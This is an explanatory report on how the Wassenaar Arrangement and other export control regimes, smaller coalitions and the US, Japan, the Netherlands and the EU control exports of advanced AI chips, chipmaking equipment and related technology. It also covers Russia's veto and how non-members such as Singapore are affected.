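# Multilateral export controls on advanced chips and AI, and how Singapore and other states carry them out

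## What export controls are and which AI items they cover

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut turbine blades for airliners or fighter jets. Computers and chips have appeared on control lists since the Cold War, and the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are now among the most disputed items.

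Few states draw up their lists alone. Four informal groups of supplier states, known as the multilateral regimes, agree on which items are sensitive. Each participating state then writes the agreed list into its own law (transposition), issues licences and pursues violators. Many states outside the groups, including Singapore, copy the lists too. Singapore belongs to none of the four regimes and is a trading hub for AI servers, which makes it a good place to look for gaps between what states have agreed, what their laws cover and what they enforce.

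### When an exporter needs permission

The permission is usually a licence, which Singapore calls a permit. An exporter applies before the goods leave, and officials examine the deal. They usually consider the destination country and the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the end user (whoever will finally use the item) and the stated end use. These considerations appear in *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter of a World Trade Organization guide, written by the secretariat of the regime for conventional arms and related dual-use items.

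Most trade does not go through licensing. The Chaudfontaine Group (2026), a circle of trade-control specialists linked to the University of Liège, says strategic trade is only a small portion of the whole. The licence requirement most often comes from a control list, a technical catalogue in which every entry has a code. The UK government explains that a product needs a British licence if it appears on the military list, the national list or the dual-use lists that derive from the multilateral regimes. Wassenaar's own dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories. An AI processor is assessed mainly under Category 3 (electronics) and a complete server mainly under Category 4 (computers), in entries such as 4A003. Entries for computing hardware are based on measurable properties such as speed, and the buyer's identity makes no difference at this stage.

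An end-user control requires a licence because of who the buyer is, even for goods that would otherwise ship freely. The best-known example is the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive items subject to US export rules without a licence. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, US allies often have no equivalent. A company on the list can therefore be an ordinary customer under an ally's law.

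Catch-all controls are end-use controls that cover unlisted items. They require an exporter to get a permit if it knows or suspects that the customer will use the item for a prohibited purpose. In 2003, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) agreed that each must have such a rule for items that may be intended for systems that deliver weapons of mass destruction. The European Union has a similar rule for unlisted surveillance technology, on human rights grounds. Catch-all controls are broad on paper, but they depend heavily on what the exporter knew and what an investigator can later prove.

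Finally, a government can restrict exports to a destination, with an embargo as the extreme case. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes embargoes and other sanctions from export controls because sanctions aim to change the behaviour of a particular state or end user, while export controls traditionally apply to all recipients to protect international security. Actual rules often mix the types of restriction. American chip controls combine a technical threshold with a set of destinations, so the same processor may need a licence for one country but not another.

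### Goods in motion, and goods that never move

AI servers often reach their final user indirectly, and the law has separate terms for the stages. Re-export means sending an item on to a further country after it has arrived from abroad. Transit means passing through a country on the same ship or aircraft, and transhipment means changing to another one on the way. If a manufacturer in Taiwan sells servers to a company in Singapore, which sends them on to Malaysia, Taiwan's law governs the first leg and Singapore's the second, and American law may apply to the chips on both. Diversion means that the servers then go to someone other than the declared end user. The officials who approved the first leg may not know where the servers are, even if they did nothing wrong.

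Software and know-how can leave a country without passing through a port. An engineer can email a chip design, give a foreign colleague a password to a server, or explain a manufacturing step over the telephone. Specialists call these intangible transfers of technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's guidance (2006) described control over them as critical to the credibility of national export control systems and encouraged states to define them clearly in law, including both oral and electronic transmission. Customs officers can do little about these transfers because there are no goods to inspect, so enforcement depends on company records and on exporters knowing that an email can need a licence.

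### The four regimes

Three of the regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and general dual-use technology, so it matters most for chips.

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Participants | China | Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 or 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and related dual-use items | 48 | In since 2004 | Out |
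| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons items | 43 (42 states and the EU) | Out | Out |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | Out | Out |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 | Out | Out |

The older groups were formed in response to specific concerns. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, reports that seven nuclear suppliers began meeting after India's first nuclear test in 1974. It dates the group's founding to that year, though SIPRI elsewhere gives 1975. A decade later, a United Nations investigation found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had bought precursors and equipment from several Western states, and Australia called the meeting that became the Australia Group. The G7 set up the missile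 regime in 1987.

None of the four regimes is based on a treaty. For this reason, the Nuclear Suppliers Group calls its participants "participating governments" rather than "members". The Australia Group's *About us* page states that participants take on no legally binding obligations, and the missile regime has no mechanism for checking compliance. Participants make a political commitment to control the items on the common list, and each decides for itself whether to allow a given export.

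The Wassenaar Arrangement binds its members loosely. Under its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), if one member refuses a licence, another may still allow a competitor in its own country to fill the same order. If the item is on the list of sensitive goods and the deal is essentially identical to one that the first state denied within the past three years, the approving state must tell the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. The missile regime is stricter, since its partners must consult the refusing state before they consider the export. The status of the Wassenaar dual-use list is not entirely firm either, since France, Russia and Ukraine recorded in a footnote to the founding document that they view it as a reference list to help in selecting goods.

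All four regimes decide by consensus, including on new list entries and new participants. One state can therefore block an addition that every other state wants, as Russia has done in recent years.

The regimes are also neutral between destinations, at least formally. Under its founding document, Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states". This was a deliberate break with its predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit group concerned with weapons of mass destruction, describes CoCom as a body of 17 states, also without a treaty, that restricted exports to communist countries from 1950. CoCom members could block one another's sales to those countries, a power that no Wassenaar state has. With the Cold War over, they agreed in November 1993 to dissolve CoCom,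 and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Russia, until recently a target of the controls, was a founding member of Wassenaar.

The NTI profile also states that Wassenaar members, unlike CoCom members, cannot veto revisions of the control lists. This seems to conflict with Wassenaar's founding document, which requires consensus for all decisions. Members do lack a veto over how another member applies the lists.

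Wassenaar can add a class of AI chip to its control list, and every participant should then require a licence to export it, whether the buyer is in Norway or China. Unlike CoCom, it cannot agree to deny the chips to China in particular. Governments that want such a policy have to adopt it individually or act together outside the regimes.

### What states must do as a matter of law

Binding duties come from elsewhere, chiefly the United Nations. The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose obligations on all member states, including Singapore and the United States. The resolution requires them to maintain effective controls over export, transit, transhipment and re-export, control related financing and transport, check end users, and punish violations.

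But the duty applies only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and "related materials". The Council defined "related materials" as items covered by relevant treaties, arrangements or national lists that could help someone design, develop, produce or use such weapons. On that wording, a powerful computer might qualify because physicists can use it to simulate a warhead, but not because an army might use it for battlefield targeting. The Council called on states to develop control lists when necessary but did not provide one, and the WTO guide notes that the resolution does not prescribe which export controls states must follow.

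UN sanctions are the other binding source. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of its yearbook chapter on 2025, counts 14 UN arms embargoes in force that year. They include the embargo on Iran, which had been suspended since 2023 and came back into effect. None of the 14 is on China, so a state that lets an ordinary Chinese company buy AI processors breaks no UN embargo, though the seller may well break American law.

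### From design software to model weights

The phrase "AI chip controls" covers a long chain of products. Engineers design a processor with specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits on silicon wafers, using manufacturing equipment and masks, the templates that carry the circuit pattern. The processor is packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Manufacturers mount several of these packages in a server, and operators fill data centres with thousands of servers. Weeks or months of computation on these servers produce a trained model. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored as a computer file.

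Governments control some of these links much more tightly than others. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European list in force since 20 November 2026 covers chips above certain performance levels, the masks used to make them, the electronic assemblies and computers that contain them, and several kinds of chipmaking tool. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which administers the country's dual-use controls, added certain high-bandwidth memory to its rules in December 2024 and clarified how those rules apply to the software keys that unlock design tools and other programs.

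Export controls apply to data centres through the servers inside them. This leaves a gap, because a customer can rent computing time in another country without importing a chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for the US Congress, lists such third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. Model weights are even harder to control because they can be sent abroad by upload, so any control on them would be a control on intangible transfers. None of Wassenaar's nine dual-use categories is devoted to AI.

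States treat these products as military partly because computing power is general. The processor that trains a model to read X-rays can train another to pick out vehicles in drone footage, and inspecting the hardware won't show which use the buyer intends. The Chaudfontaine Group lists autonomous weapons and cyber defence as military uses of AI, and healthcare and transport as civilian ones. American officials add a reason specific to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy seeks to thwart China's military-civil fusion, a set of policies for turning commercial advances in semiconductors and AI to military ends. A civilian buyer's promise of civilian use is less reliable if the buyer may pass the technology to the army.

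The military argument for the controls is sound, but governments also have another motive. SIPRI says the American chip restrictions since 2018 aim both to keep China from using US technology to advance its military capabilities and to preserve American technological leadership. Wassenaar's stated purposes include preventing military build-ups but not keeping a commercial lead, and its founding document also includes a promise not to impede genuine civil transactions. Because the same rule can serve both aims, states that dislike it can call it economic rivalry and states that like it can call it security, and neither side is simply wrong. SIPRI worries that controls aimed at particular countries, or serving purely strategic interests, erode the legitimacy of the regimes.

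### Who is in Wassenaar and who is not

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) list the same 42 participants. They include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are home to the leading makers of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. India was the last to join, in 2017. The participants do not include Taiwan, where factories produce most of the world's advanced AI processors; Singapore and Malaysia, two important stops for finished servers; or China, the main target of American controls.

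China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the other three regimes in the same decade. According to SIPRI, those applications stalled over concerns about China's proliferation record, and its interest then faded.

A state outside the Wassenaar Arrangement can adopt its control list, because the list is public, but it does not receive the information that participants exchange. Participants notify one another when they refuse licences to buyers in non-participating states, and they keep these notices confidential. If Japan refuses a sensitive export to a suspicious firm in Singapore, it should notify the other participants, including Russia. The arrangement does not require it to tell Singapore, whose officials might have the most use for the firm's name. Japan can still pass the name on through ordinary diplomatic channels, and the regimes make some effort to reach outsiders.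 Brockmann and Héau record visits by the chair of the missile regime to Singapore and Malaysia on consecutive days in May 2023. Wassenaar also briefed non-participants in 2025 on changes to its lists, which will help an official in Singapore classify a server but not judge the firm buying it.

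## How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list, and why recent chip proposals failed

One of the 42 participating states must first propose any new item for the Wassenaar list. Technical specialists review the proposal during the year, and the states adopt it at their December Plenary if none objects. The amended list then goes online for each state to write into its own law. In 2021 the states used this procedure to control software for designing the most advanced chips. They have agreed on much less since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and proposals on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips have all failed.

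### From a proposal to a published entry

When a government restricts a product alone, its exporters lose sales to foreign competitors, so it has a commercial reason to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which meets in Vienna. The US government can quickly impose a temporary control on a product that no list covers, but American law requires it to submit the control to Wassenaar. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* describes how it used this power in January 2020 to control software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

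Wassenaar's Experts Group examines proposals for the control lists, while its General Working Group deals with policy. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, both prepare recommendations for the Plenary, where all participants make the decision. Governments keep the deliberations confidential, so outsiders see the finished lists but not the failed drafts.

If members can't reach consensus, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) provide neither a majority vote nor a casting vote for the chair, who changes every year. Deletions and corrections also need consensus, so one state can block the removal of an outdated entry as well as the addition of a new one. Members can sometimes reach consensus without meeting. In 2004 they amended an annex on reporting by a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

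Wassenaar publishes its new lists quickly, but members can take more than a year to put them into national law. The 2025 Plenary ended on 4 December, and the new lists were published the next day, according to the Chaudfontaine Group's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Wassenaar decisions are only "politically binding", in the words of the WTO guide, and each state sets its own date for adopting them, so members can have different lists in force at the same time. The United States published its rule on the December 2019 decisions in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 March 2021, almost 16 months later. It was quicker with the December 2022 decisions, publishing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) on 18 October 2023. According to the National Law Review, the latest EU list took effect on 20 November 2026, more than eleven months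 after the 2025 Plenary.

### What makes an item eligible

Members agreed on the first version of their listing criteria in 1994, before the arrangement formally existed. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a listed dual-use item must be a major or key element for the indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members should also consider whether buyers can get the item from states outside the arrangement, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can write a clear and objective specification for it. If another regime already controls the item, members should normally not list it.

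AI processors meet some of these criteria better than others. Their speed can be measured, so a control can specify it, although the choice of measure matters a great deal. The foreign availability criterion is harder to meet because most advanced processors come from Taiwan, and a Wassenaar control would cover them only if Taiwan adopted the same control. Chipmaking equipment meets this criterion better because its leading suppliers are in participating states.

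A badly worded control can take years to correct. In 2013 members added controls related to intrusion software, which defeats a computer's defences, and the wording threatened to cover tools that security researchers use to find flaws. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes the correction four years later, which exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. In the same month members relaxed the controls on computers, partly because a performance threshold that once covered only supercomputers can cover ordinary servers a few years later.

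The dual-use list also has two annexes for more serious items. The Sensitive List is for key elements of advanced conventional military capabilities whose spread would significantly undermine the arrangement's objectives. The Very Sensitive List is a subset for elements essential to the most advanced capabilities. A note to the criteria advises against putting general commercial components on the Sensitive List except in special circumstances, which makes it harder to argue for adding a processor that cloud companies buy in bulk.

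### What members report when they refuse a licence

Members learn more about a refused sale if the item is in these annexes. For items on the ordinary dual-use list, members report refusals to buyers in non-participating states twice a year, in aggregate. The suggested contents are the destination country, the list code, the quantities and the reason for refusal, but not the buyer's name. For items in the annexes, members report each refusal separately within 60 days, and the suggested contents include the names and addresses of the end user and any intermediaries. Twice a year, they also report in aggregate the licences they have granted for these items.

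Suppose Germany blocks a sale of servers to a front company in a country outside the arrangement. If the servers are on the ordinary list, Italian officials may learn months later that Germany blocked a sale of some servers to that country, and in the meantime the company can apply to an Italian supplier. If the servers are on the Sensitive List, Italy should have the company's name within two months.

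Listing an item leaves the licensing decision with the exporting state, so Italy could still approve the sale. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, so it needed a Dutch licence, but the arrangement gave the United States no power to block one. The Star's *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington campaigned to persuade the Dutch government to refuse.

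### The design-software control of 2021

In December 2021 members agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), which chipmakers were then adopting for their most advanced processors. A transistor is a tiny switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel through which the current flows, which reduces leakage and lets engineers make the switch smaller. Engineers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so a state that controls the design software has some control over who can design such chips.

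The entry covers electronic computer-aided design software specially designed for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure. It fits the listing criteria well because a few companies, mostly American, dominate the supply of advanced design software, and because a transistor's structure does not go out of date as a speed threshold does. The words "specially designed" leave some room for argument, since one software package may serve several generations of transistor.

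Members also agreed to control gallium oxide and diamond substrates, the base layers on which manufacturers build devices. Both materials are ultra-wide-bandgap semiconductors, meaning their electrons need unusually large amounts of energy to carry a current. Devices made from them can withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon devices, which is useful in radar and military power systems.

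The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the US rule on the software and the two materials on 15 August 2022, about eight months after the agreement. The remaining decisions from December 2021 took effect on 24 February and 14 March 2023, according to *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. So even in a successful case, the United States took more than a year to put the whole package into law.

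American notices date the agreement to the December 2021 Plenary. But the arrangement says that it held no plenary between 2019 and 2022 because of the pandemic, so members probably reached the agreement without their usual meeting in Vienna. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than three months after the agreement.

### What members have agreed since the invasion

The Plenary chair publishes a short statement of outcomes after each meeting. The table combines four of these from the Wassenaar Arrangement, starting with the first after the invasion: *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and the 2025 statement. The statements give examples of changes, not full lists.

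| Plenary | New controls named | Other changes named |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries on high-performance computers and certain lasers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | Updated entries on high-performance electronic equipment |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing metal alloy powders for 3D printing | Clarified an entry on substrates for semiconductor manufacturing |
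| 2025 | None | Updated or clarified entries on lasers and imaging sensors; removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems |

Russia must have accepted all of these changes, or at least not objected. It allowed a new control on submarine motors nine months into the war, so it has used its veto selectively. The 2023 control on production equipment is the most relevant to the dispute over chips, although the chair's statement does not identify the equipment.

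The statements do not mention proposals that failed. SIPRI refers to several major ones since 2022 and lists quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the subjects members have discussed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* reports that proposals on quantum computers and metal 3D printing equipment made no progress in the 2023 and 2024 cycles. The best evidence on AI chips comes from a European Parliament research briefing. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the briefing and names advanced computing circuits, quantum technology, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors among the items that Russia blocked and the EU then listed itself.

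The Bulletin also writes that Russia has prevented updates to the arrangement since 2022, which is too strong given the table. Its narrower complaint, that members have agreed on no significant additions, is more defensible. In 2024 members agreed to control the technology for making metal powders, but states adopted controls outside the consensus for the printers that use such powders.

### How much is known about Russia's part

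Because the deliberations are confidential, there is no public voting record. The clearest testimony comes from Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's top trade official. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) quotes him on controls agreed multilaterally "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". The Commission had been more cautious in January 2024, when it wrote only of reports that Russia was blocking controls. SIPRI says without qualification that Russia has used its position to veto new entries in the three regimes to which it belongs. The veto is therefore well established, but the drafts and Russian officials' objections to each are not public.

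According to an analysis summarised by WorldECR (2024), Russia values its membership for the status it confers, as insurance against the arrangement being used against it, and for the chance to veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. The mixture of blocked and accepted proposals fits this explanation. Russia is blocking additions to a list that it regards as an aid to selecting goods. A footnote describes the dual-use list as a reference list, and only Russia and Ukraine have remained in that footnote since France withdrew from it in 2009.

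The veto probably does little to help Russia buy Western chips, because American and European sanctions already restrict those sales. It matters more in countries that rely on Wassenaar to decide what they control. India and Türkiye, for example, would have committed to controlling an AI chip if the Plenary had listed it. Without an entry, they have no such commitment, and states outside the arrangement have no entry to copy into their own control lists.

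According to SIPRI, negotiations over new entries can be lengthy even without a Russian veto. Some items are also hard to specify. A quantum computer's power, for example, depends on how many qubits (the basic units of quantum information) it has and how often operations on them go wrong, so the number of qubits alone is misleading.

Even without Russia's veto, Wassenaar could not have copied an American policy that singles out China. Russia has probably blocked only a country-neutral list entry for advanced chips.

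The other members can hardly remove Russia, because the founding rules contain no procedure for expulsion and decisions require consensus, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a workaround called "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes two versions, one that excludes Russia from the arrangement and one in which the other members carry on without it.

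Admitting new members also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia has kept Montenegro out. The European Commission said that one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked Albania's accession too.

### American withdrawal and the Korean chairmanship

The United States has also become less active. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and, according to SIPRI, sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. SIPRI says the country was a leading member of all four regimes "until recently". The change matters most in the Experts Group, where a proposal's supporters must defend it line by line to specialists from other states. Many of the companies that know most about AI chips are based in the United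 States, and few other governments could easily replace its expertise.

The Republic of Korea took over the Plenary chair on 1 January 2026, and the Netherlands remained chair of the Experts Group. These are the most important posts for the lists, and both countries have a large stake in the chip industry, but neither could overrule an objection. The next Plenary, marking the arrangement's 30th anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026. In late November the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still carried the lists agreed in 2025, and by 5 December no outcome of the 2026 meeting had appeared.

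### Whether the arrangement is still useful

Critics of the arrangement think that consensus has made it obsolete for fast-moving technology. They object both to the veto and to the timetable, which is slow even when everyone agrees. A government that identifies a worrying chip in January can get it onto the list in December at the earliest, and its own law may not change until late the following year. Leading chip designers now release a new generation about once a year, so the chip's successor may already be on sale when the control takes effect.

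A failed proposal does not stop a state from acting alone. In a 2003 statement, members reserved the right to restrict exports for other reasons of public policy. They also committed to a catch-all control, but only for military uses in destinations under a UN or regional arms embargo. An unlisted AI chip for a civilian buyer falls outside that control. A government that wants to control the chip generally has to write its own entry.

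SIPRI responds to the critics that those national entries have often come out of discussions in Vienna. Members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there, failed to agree formally, and later adopted controls at home or through the EU. Proposals for a replacement body have gained little support, which SIPRI takes as a sign that the regimes still do something no other forum does. SIPRI notes in its yearbook chapter on 2023 that the regimes bring together licensing officials, technical experts, and enforcement and intelligence officers. In its yearbook summary for 2025, it also credits them with incremental updates to their lists despite the war.

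The EU's description of its own list supports SIPRI's account. In The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, the European Commission attributes some of the 2026 additions to commitments that EU states accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". The National Law Review describes the same commitments as falling outside the consensus decisions. Both descriptions can be right if like-minded members used the arrangement to agree on a common text and then adopted it without the whole membership.

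SIPRI's argument is convincing for states that take part in these discussions, but it is weaker for other states, and for those like Singapore the critics are closer to the truth. Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, called the control lists a public good, open to any interested country, in *General Debate Statement*. The secretariat also holds regular outreach discussions with 45 non-members. But a control that Japan and the Netherlands work out in Vienna and then adopt at home never enters the list that non-members can download. A non-member that copies the Wassenaar list exactly will therefore miss the newest chip controls and has to find them in the laws of a dozen states.

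### The case for reviving China's application

SIPRI suggests that members could review China's stalled application and its applications to the Australia Group and the missile regime. Since 2023 China has greatly expanded its own controls, particularly on critical minerals, and has used them to retaliate against other states. Bringing China further into the regimes might encourage it to drop controls that go beyond the common lists. India and Mexico offer some precedent, since both once suspected the regimes of denying them advanced technology and later joined at least one. China also spoke well of the regimes in a white paper at the end of 2025.

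China's record at the United Nations is less encouraging, because it has promoted a resolution that many states and commentators regard as an attempt to delegitimise American-led export controls. According to SIPRI, fifteen states that had not voted for the resolution in 2022 did so in 2024, while four that had supported it did not. Wassenaar's admission criteria include adherence to the other regimes' policies and fully effective export controls. William Reinsch, who ran US export controls in the 1990s, told The Star that China would have to make progress on international norms for non-proliferation and arms sales, and was "not there yet". SIPRI itself calls Chinese membership highly challenging in present conditions.

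Admitting China looks counterproductive for chip controls in particular. China would gain a veto over new entries and would have a stronger motive than Russia to use it against controls on AI processors and chipmaking tools. Members have to report refused sales only when the buyer is in a non-participating state, so they would no longer have to report refusals to Chinese companies. Chinese officials would also start to receive the confidential notices about buyers elsewhere.

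## How smaller groups of states agree controls without consensus

When one state blocks a proposal in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the proposal's supporters can each write the same text into their own law and exempt one another from most licensing requirements. Specialists call this a plurilateral control. Since 2023, states have used this method to control chipmaking equipment, quantum computers and AI processors, without a treaty or a secretariat.

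Suppose Russia blocks an entry on a new kind of etching machine, and the United States and Italy both adopt it anyway. An American manufacturer can then ship the machine to Italy without applying for a licence, because an Italian buyer who wants to send it on to China will need the Italian government's permission. If Italy has not adopted the entry, the American authorities cannot rely on that check and keep the licence requirement. The exemption therefore rewards states that adopt the control.

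The codes show which entries come from a common draft. The American versions usually have a number in the 900s and the EU versions one in the 500s, and the last digits often match. Quantum computers, for example, are listed as 4A906 in the United States and 4A506 in the EU. The know-how for making chips with gate-all-around transistors is listed as 3E905 in the United States and 3E505 in the EU.

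### The American rule of September 2024

On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking tools, gate-all-around know-how and metal 3D printers. The bureau put the rule into effect immediately on national security grounds. It described the controls as consistent with those of several partners and promised to keep seeking a multilateral listing, as American law requires.

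The same rule created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets exporters send a listed item to, among or within the countries the bureau has approved for that item. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) describes these as a small group of countries with harmonised controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the approvals in a table, which is the closest thing to a public record of the group's members. The 1 November 2024 version, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), shows large differences between close allies. For metal 3D printers, the approved partners were Italy and the United Kingdom from 6 September, Finland from 17 September and Norway from 1 November. Germany, home to several leading makers of these printers,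 was not listed. For electronics that work at the very low temperatures inside quantum computers, Canada, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom qualified in full, but Australia and France only in part.

The group also changed quickly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), Denmark, Finland and Japan were added to the table on 17 September, eleven days after the rule appeared. Exporters had to check the item, destination and date before relying on the exception.

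Britain added national entries to its control list in April 2024 and Canada did so in July 2024, both before the United States. The entries covered quantum computers and some advanced semiconductor technology. Britain then made a larger update to match the EU's revised list. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*, published on Mondaq, that ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, two days after the EU's list took effect. The UK government's resulting consolidated list is dated 16 December 2025.

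### Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment

The 2024 rule covered only some chipmaking tools. The United States had already restricted sales of many others to China in October 2022, but its manufacturers risked losing business to Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. It therefore negotiated with the Japanese and Dutch governments, which adopted their own controls in 2023.

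Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023. It covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, depositing, heating, patterning, etching and inspecting the materials in a chip. The rule does not name China, but China is not among the 42 countries and regions for which it simplifies licensing.

The Dutch rule followed on 1 September 2023. It covers some deposition equipment and the more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water. The government had already refused to let ASML ship the more precise extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. It extended the rule to two older immersion models in September 2024 and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

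The extension of September 2024 shows how the Americans and the Dutch share control in practice. Washington had asserted jurisdiction over the two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, although ASML builds them in the Netherlands. The Dutch regained licensing authority over them by adopting a control that the Americans wanted. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in the partisan American newsletter Amuse on X, cites ASML's disclosure that licensing moved from the American government to the Dutch once the Dutch had updated their rules.

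The three countries still have different rules on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so this difference matters as much as many of the differences between the countries' control lists.

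### The EU's legal obstacle

EU states share one control list, Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission can update it without the full legislative process, but the changes must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted in the regimes or through treaties. This worked well while the regimes were adding new technology. Once Russia began blocking additions, the Commission had no consensus decision on them to add to the list.

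A member state could still act alone under Article 9 of the regulation, as the Netherlands did. Article 10 then allows, but does not require, other member states to apply its list entries to their own exporters. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the latest compilation of these national lists, published in July 2026, which includes Dutch entries on chipmaking equipment and Finnish ones on high-performance chips. Because the EU has a single market, differences between the lists give a buyer a reason to order through the member state with the shortest one.

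To get round the obstacle, the Commission proposed in its White Paper of January 2024 that the member states confirm that they accepted the blocked controls as international commitments. The Commission would then add the items to Annex I in the usual way. The member states gave this confirmation on 23 May 2025. According to the recitals to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

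The regulation requires a commitment accepted in a regime, but the Wassenaar Plenary had adopted no decision creating one. The Commission reads the requirement to mean that a state can take on a commitment as a participant even when the participants as a whole do not. This reading is harder to apply to Cyprus, which belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar.

The Commission has a reasonable defence. Every member state agreed, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU each had at least two months to object before the list took effect. This defence holds if the rule is meant to stop the Commission from inventing controls that member states do not want, but it is much weaker if the rule is meant to tie the EU to genuinely international decisions.

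### What the EU added in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 regulation took effect on 15 November 2025 and the next one, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, on 20 November 2026. Both bind exporters in every member state without national legislation. The main entries on chips and computing below come from the 2025 regulation, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the National Law Review and the software company AEB's guide, *Check your material master*.

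| EU entry | Items added in 2025 | Main changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3A501 | Chips with very high computing performance; chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below | Less powerful data-centre chips with high performance for their size |
| 4A507 | Computers, assemblies and components containing the high-performance chips | Wider coverage to match the new chips; analogue computers |
| 4A506 | Quantum computers | Entry kept, but the general control on their technology removed |
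| 3B501 | Equipment for growing crystal layers, lithography, dry etching and deposition; EUV masks and their protective membranes | Tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, processing EUV photoresist, inspecting EUV masks and cleaning single wafers |
| 3B503, 3B504 | Scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips; equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures | No major change |
| 3E505 | Know-how for making gate-all-around chips | No major change |

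The 2025 chip entry, 3A501.a.16, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, and the formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 750 × 8 = 6,000, which is the EU threshold.

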